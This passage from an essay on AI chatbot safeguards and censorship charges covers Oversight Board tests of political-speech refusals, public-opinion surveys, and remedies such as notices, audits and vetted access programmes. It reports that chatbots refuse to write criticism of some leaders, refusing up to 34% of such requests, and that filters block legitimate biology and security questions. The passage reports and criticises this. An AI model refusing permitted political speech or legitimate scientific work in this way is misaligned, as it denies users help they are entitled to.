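A third case concerns speech alone. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, tested whether chatbots would write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% about places with restrictive ones. In an example from Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

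The Oversight Board points out that the models also applied the restrictions to people outside the countries that impose them. The Board doesn't know why. The models may have absorbed local norms from their training data, or developers may have made them cautious about laws against insulting a monarch.

These refusals are much better evidence for the charge of viewpoint censorship than Fable's blocked biology questions are, but separating the weapons filter would not fix any of them. An AI company could hand its entire weapons policy to an outside body, and its chatbot might still refuse to mock the king of Thailand. Separation would make such refusals harder to excuse, however, because nobody could plausibly call a rude poem about a monarch a weapons risk.

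### What the public thinks

Most Americans don't share the critics' view of either content moderation or blocking catastrophic misuse. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 US adults in January what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. The table shows the share who answered "should not be allowed".

| Group | Give instructions for making weapons | Generate hate speech against protected groups |
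|---|---|---|
| All adults | 81% | 84% |
| Democrats | 89% | 92% |
| Independents | 76% | 78% |
| Republicans | 80% | 84% |
| Harris voters | 87% | 94% |
| Trump voters | 76% | 80% |

Every group was at least as willing to forbid hate speech as weapons instructions. The differences are too small to conclude much from, but they don't support the idea that the public accepts weapons filters and resents speech filters. Only about one Trump voter in ten would allow either. The gap between Harris and Trump voters was slightly wider for hate speech (14 points) than for weapons instructions (11 points), which is consistent with hate speech being a slightly more partisan issue.

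The wording of the questions limits what they can show. "Weapons" could include a homemade hunting rifle, which may have lowered support for a ban. The hate-speech question described text that most people would find repulsive and left out jokes, quotations and harsh criticism of a religion, where most of the disputes are. Respondents also tended to favor restrictions. More than half would stop AI tools from giving medical information even without a diagnosis, so many of them might have approved of blocking Ben Thompson's question about weight-loss drugs.

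They felt much the same about social media. Fifty-six percent thought the major platforms weren't strict enough about content, and 7% thought they were too strict. Among Trump voters, the figures were 44% and 12%.

An older survey found a clearer difference, though mainly in Germany. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate how important various features were in choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans rated measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" 5.65 on average and efforts to reduce bias 5.54. Germans rated them 5.29 and 4.75. Using AI to promote an aspirational view of society scored lower still, at 4.55 in the US and 4.43 in Germany.

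These results fit the idea that support falls as a restriction becomes more political. They provide little evidence about support for restricting weapons content and hate speech in particular, because respondents who rated "harmful content" could have had either in mind, and reducing bias is a different task from blocking slurs.

In the survey, people who care strongly about free speech rated safety measures as slightly more important than other people did. Earlier research on social media had often found that such people resisted moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not think of a chatbot's output as human speech. If so, the comparison between a blocked answer and a deleted post, which is central to the censorship charge, may persuade fewer people than critics hope.

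Political speech divides people more. In a May 2025 poll by FIRE, the free-speech group that Greg Lukianoff heads, about 47% of respondents said protecting free speech in politics should come first, even if that meant tolerating some deceptive content. FIRE also cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 55% of Americans supported government restrictions on false information online, and a 2024 Axios poll in which more Americans feared misinformation from politicians than from AI. People seem willing to let the government restrict speech even though they distrust politicians.

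Majority support doesn't refute the censorship charge, since speech protections exist largely for unpopular speakers. None of these surveys tested the effect of separation, either. Researchers could test it by describing the same weapons filter to two random groups, telling one that the company's hate-speech team runs it and the other that an independent team does, and asking both whether the filter is censorship.

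### Notices, appeals and audits

Other measures address the complaints about power and secrecy more directly than separation does.

Publishing the rules is the obvious response to the censorship charge, but an attacker could learn from a complete weapons policy which steps matter most. A company could publish the subjects it restricts, with many examples of allowed and blocked questions, and keep the technical scenarios in a confidential annex for outside reviewers. A biologist could use the public part to see whether a block was a mistake. Publishing it would also commit the company to a scope, so any later expansion would require a visible change.

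Visible notices show users that a filter has acted. Fable 5 launched with a fairly frank notice that its safeguards flagged most cybersecurity and biology topics and "may flag safe, normal content as well." A screenshot of the notice soon circulated on X as evidence of censorship. A company that hid its filters would avoid such screenshots until someone discovered the filters. The reaction to Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research suggests that discovery is worse than a visible notice, since those limits drew protests from people who normally defend the company.

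The notice still didn't identify the rule that the question had broken, or let the user tell a deliberate restriction from an error. A notice reading "Fable doesn't answer questions about virology" would do both. More detail would also help attackers, who could adjust a prompt until the stated reason changed, so it makes sense to name the subject but not the words that triggered the filter.

Appeals work badly at this scale. On the podcast with colleagues, Frazier pointed out that Meta's Oversight Board hears a minuscule share of the appeals against Facebook's decisions, which gives an illusion of due process. Appeals suit chatbots even less, because a student who wanted help with tonight's biology homework can't use it a month later, when restoring a deleted post would still do its author some good. An appeal is still worth having if it changes the rule for the next person who asks.

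Random audits can find bad rules faster. Suppose a weapons filter flags 5,000 exchanges a day. Reviewing every one would take a large staff, but an outside auditor could read a random 400 and estimate the share that fell outside the company's own policy to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor could repeat this each quarter for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and publish the results. Users' privacy is an obstacle, so the auditor might have to work inside the company on conversations with names removed.

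An audited error rate would also supply the starting figure that Anthropic left out when it announced its cut in biology fallbacks.

An audit against the company's policy can't show that the policy is right. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta data scientist, made a similar point on the podcast about the figures social media companies publish. The number of posts that meet a company's definition of bullying can fall while just as many users feel bullied, so he would rather ask users. For a chatbot, that would mean asking biologists how often a filter stopped legitimate work, and asking people across the political spectrum whether answers seemed slanted.

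Outsiders can do some of this without permission. The Oversight Board needed only access to the models to compare leaflets about different leaders.

### Trusted access and the privileged class

Trusted access does more than any other remedy to give legitimate users what they want, but it is also the most open to the charge that companies favour some users over others. Anthropic runs one such program for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and another for security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, while the models that everyone else uses block most cybersecurity work.

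The result is two classes of user. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a person outside the programme is using a system that could answer the question but has safeguards that block it. The main barrier is approval rather than money. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens, which an amateur could afford for a short project. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world, but a cheaper subscription doesn't remove the safeguards.

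The criteria for approval favor institutions. In 2025, Anthropic described vetting users by hand for organizational legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. A pharmaceutical company can easily meet these sensible requirements for unrestricted help with pathogens, but a retired virologist working from home probably can't. Nationality has mattered too. According to eWeek, only selected US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out.

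In the short run, vetting takes nothing away from anyone, because without it the company would have to either block the vetted scientists too or open the model to everybody. Over time, though, exempting universities and drug companies removes the most influential users from the group that suffers from false positives. Only students and amateurs would be left to complain, and the company would have less reason to improve the general filter. Anthropic did narrow that filter in August, which is mildly reassuring.

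The opposite objection is that vetting isn't strict enough. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily, with no law to guide it. A scientific career doesn't guarantee good intentions, but scientists may mean no harm even if their research could support a weapon. A careful programme therefore has to review the project as well as the person, and keep monitoring members after it grants them access. Members can ask questions more freely, but the monitoring reduces their privacy.

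Giving the vetting to someone else would address the worry about corporate power, but the most likely candidate is the government. Anthropic has already worked with US officials on its biology access programme. There are good reasons to involve officials, since they may know things about foreign weapons programmes that a company doesn't. But they could also use that role to exclude a university that had annoyed the president. An independent panel of scientists that published its criteria and had to explain each rejection would be harder to misuse.

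Requiring less proof for less dangerous help would also make the privileged class less exclusive. The three levels for security work are a start. A biology programme could have a low level for routine laboratory methods, such as removing human DNA from a sample, and accept a short project description and a reference from another scientist as proof. The retired virologist might qualify for that level, even if nobody would give her unrestricted help with a live pathogen.
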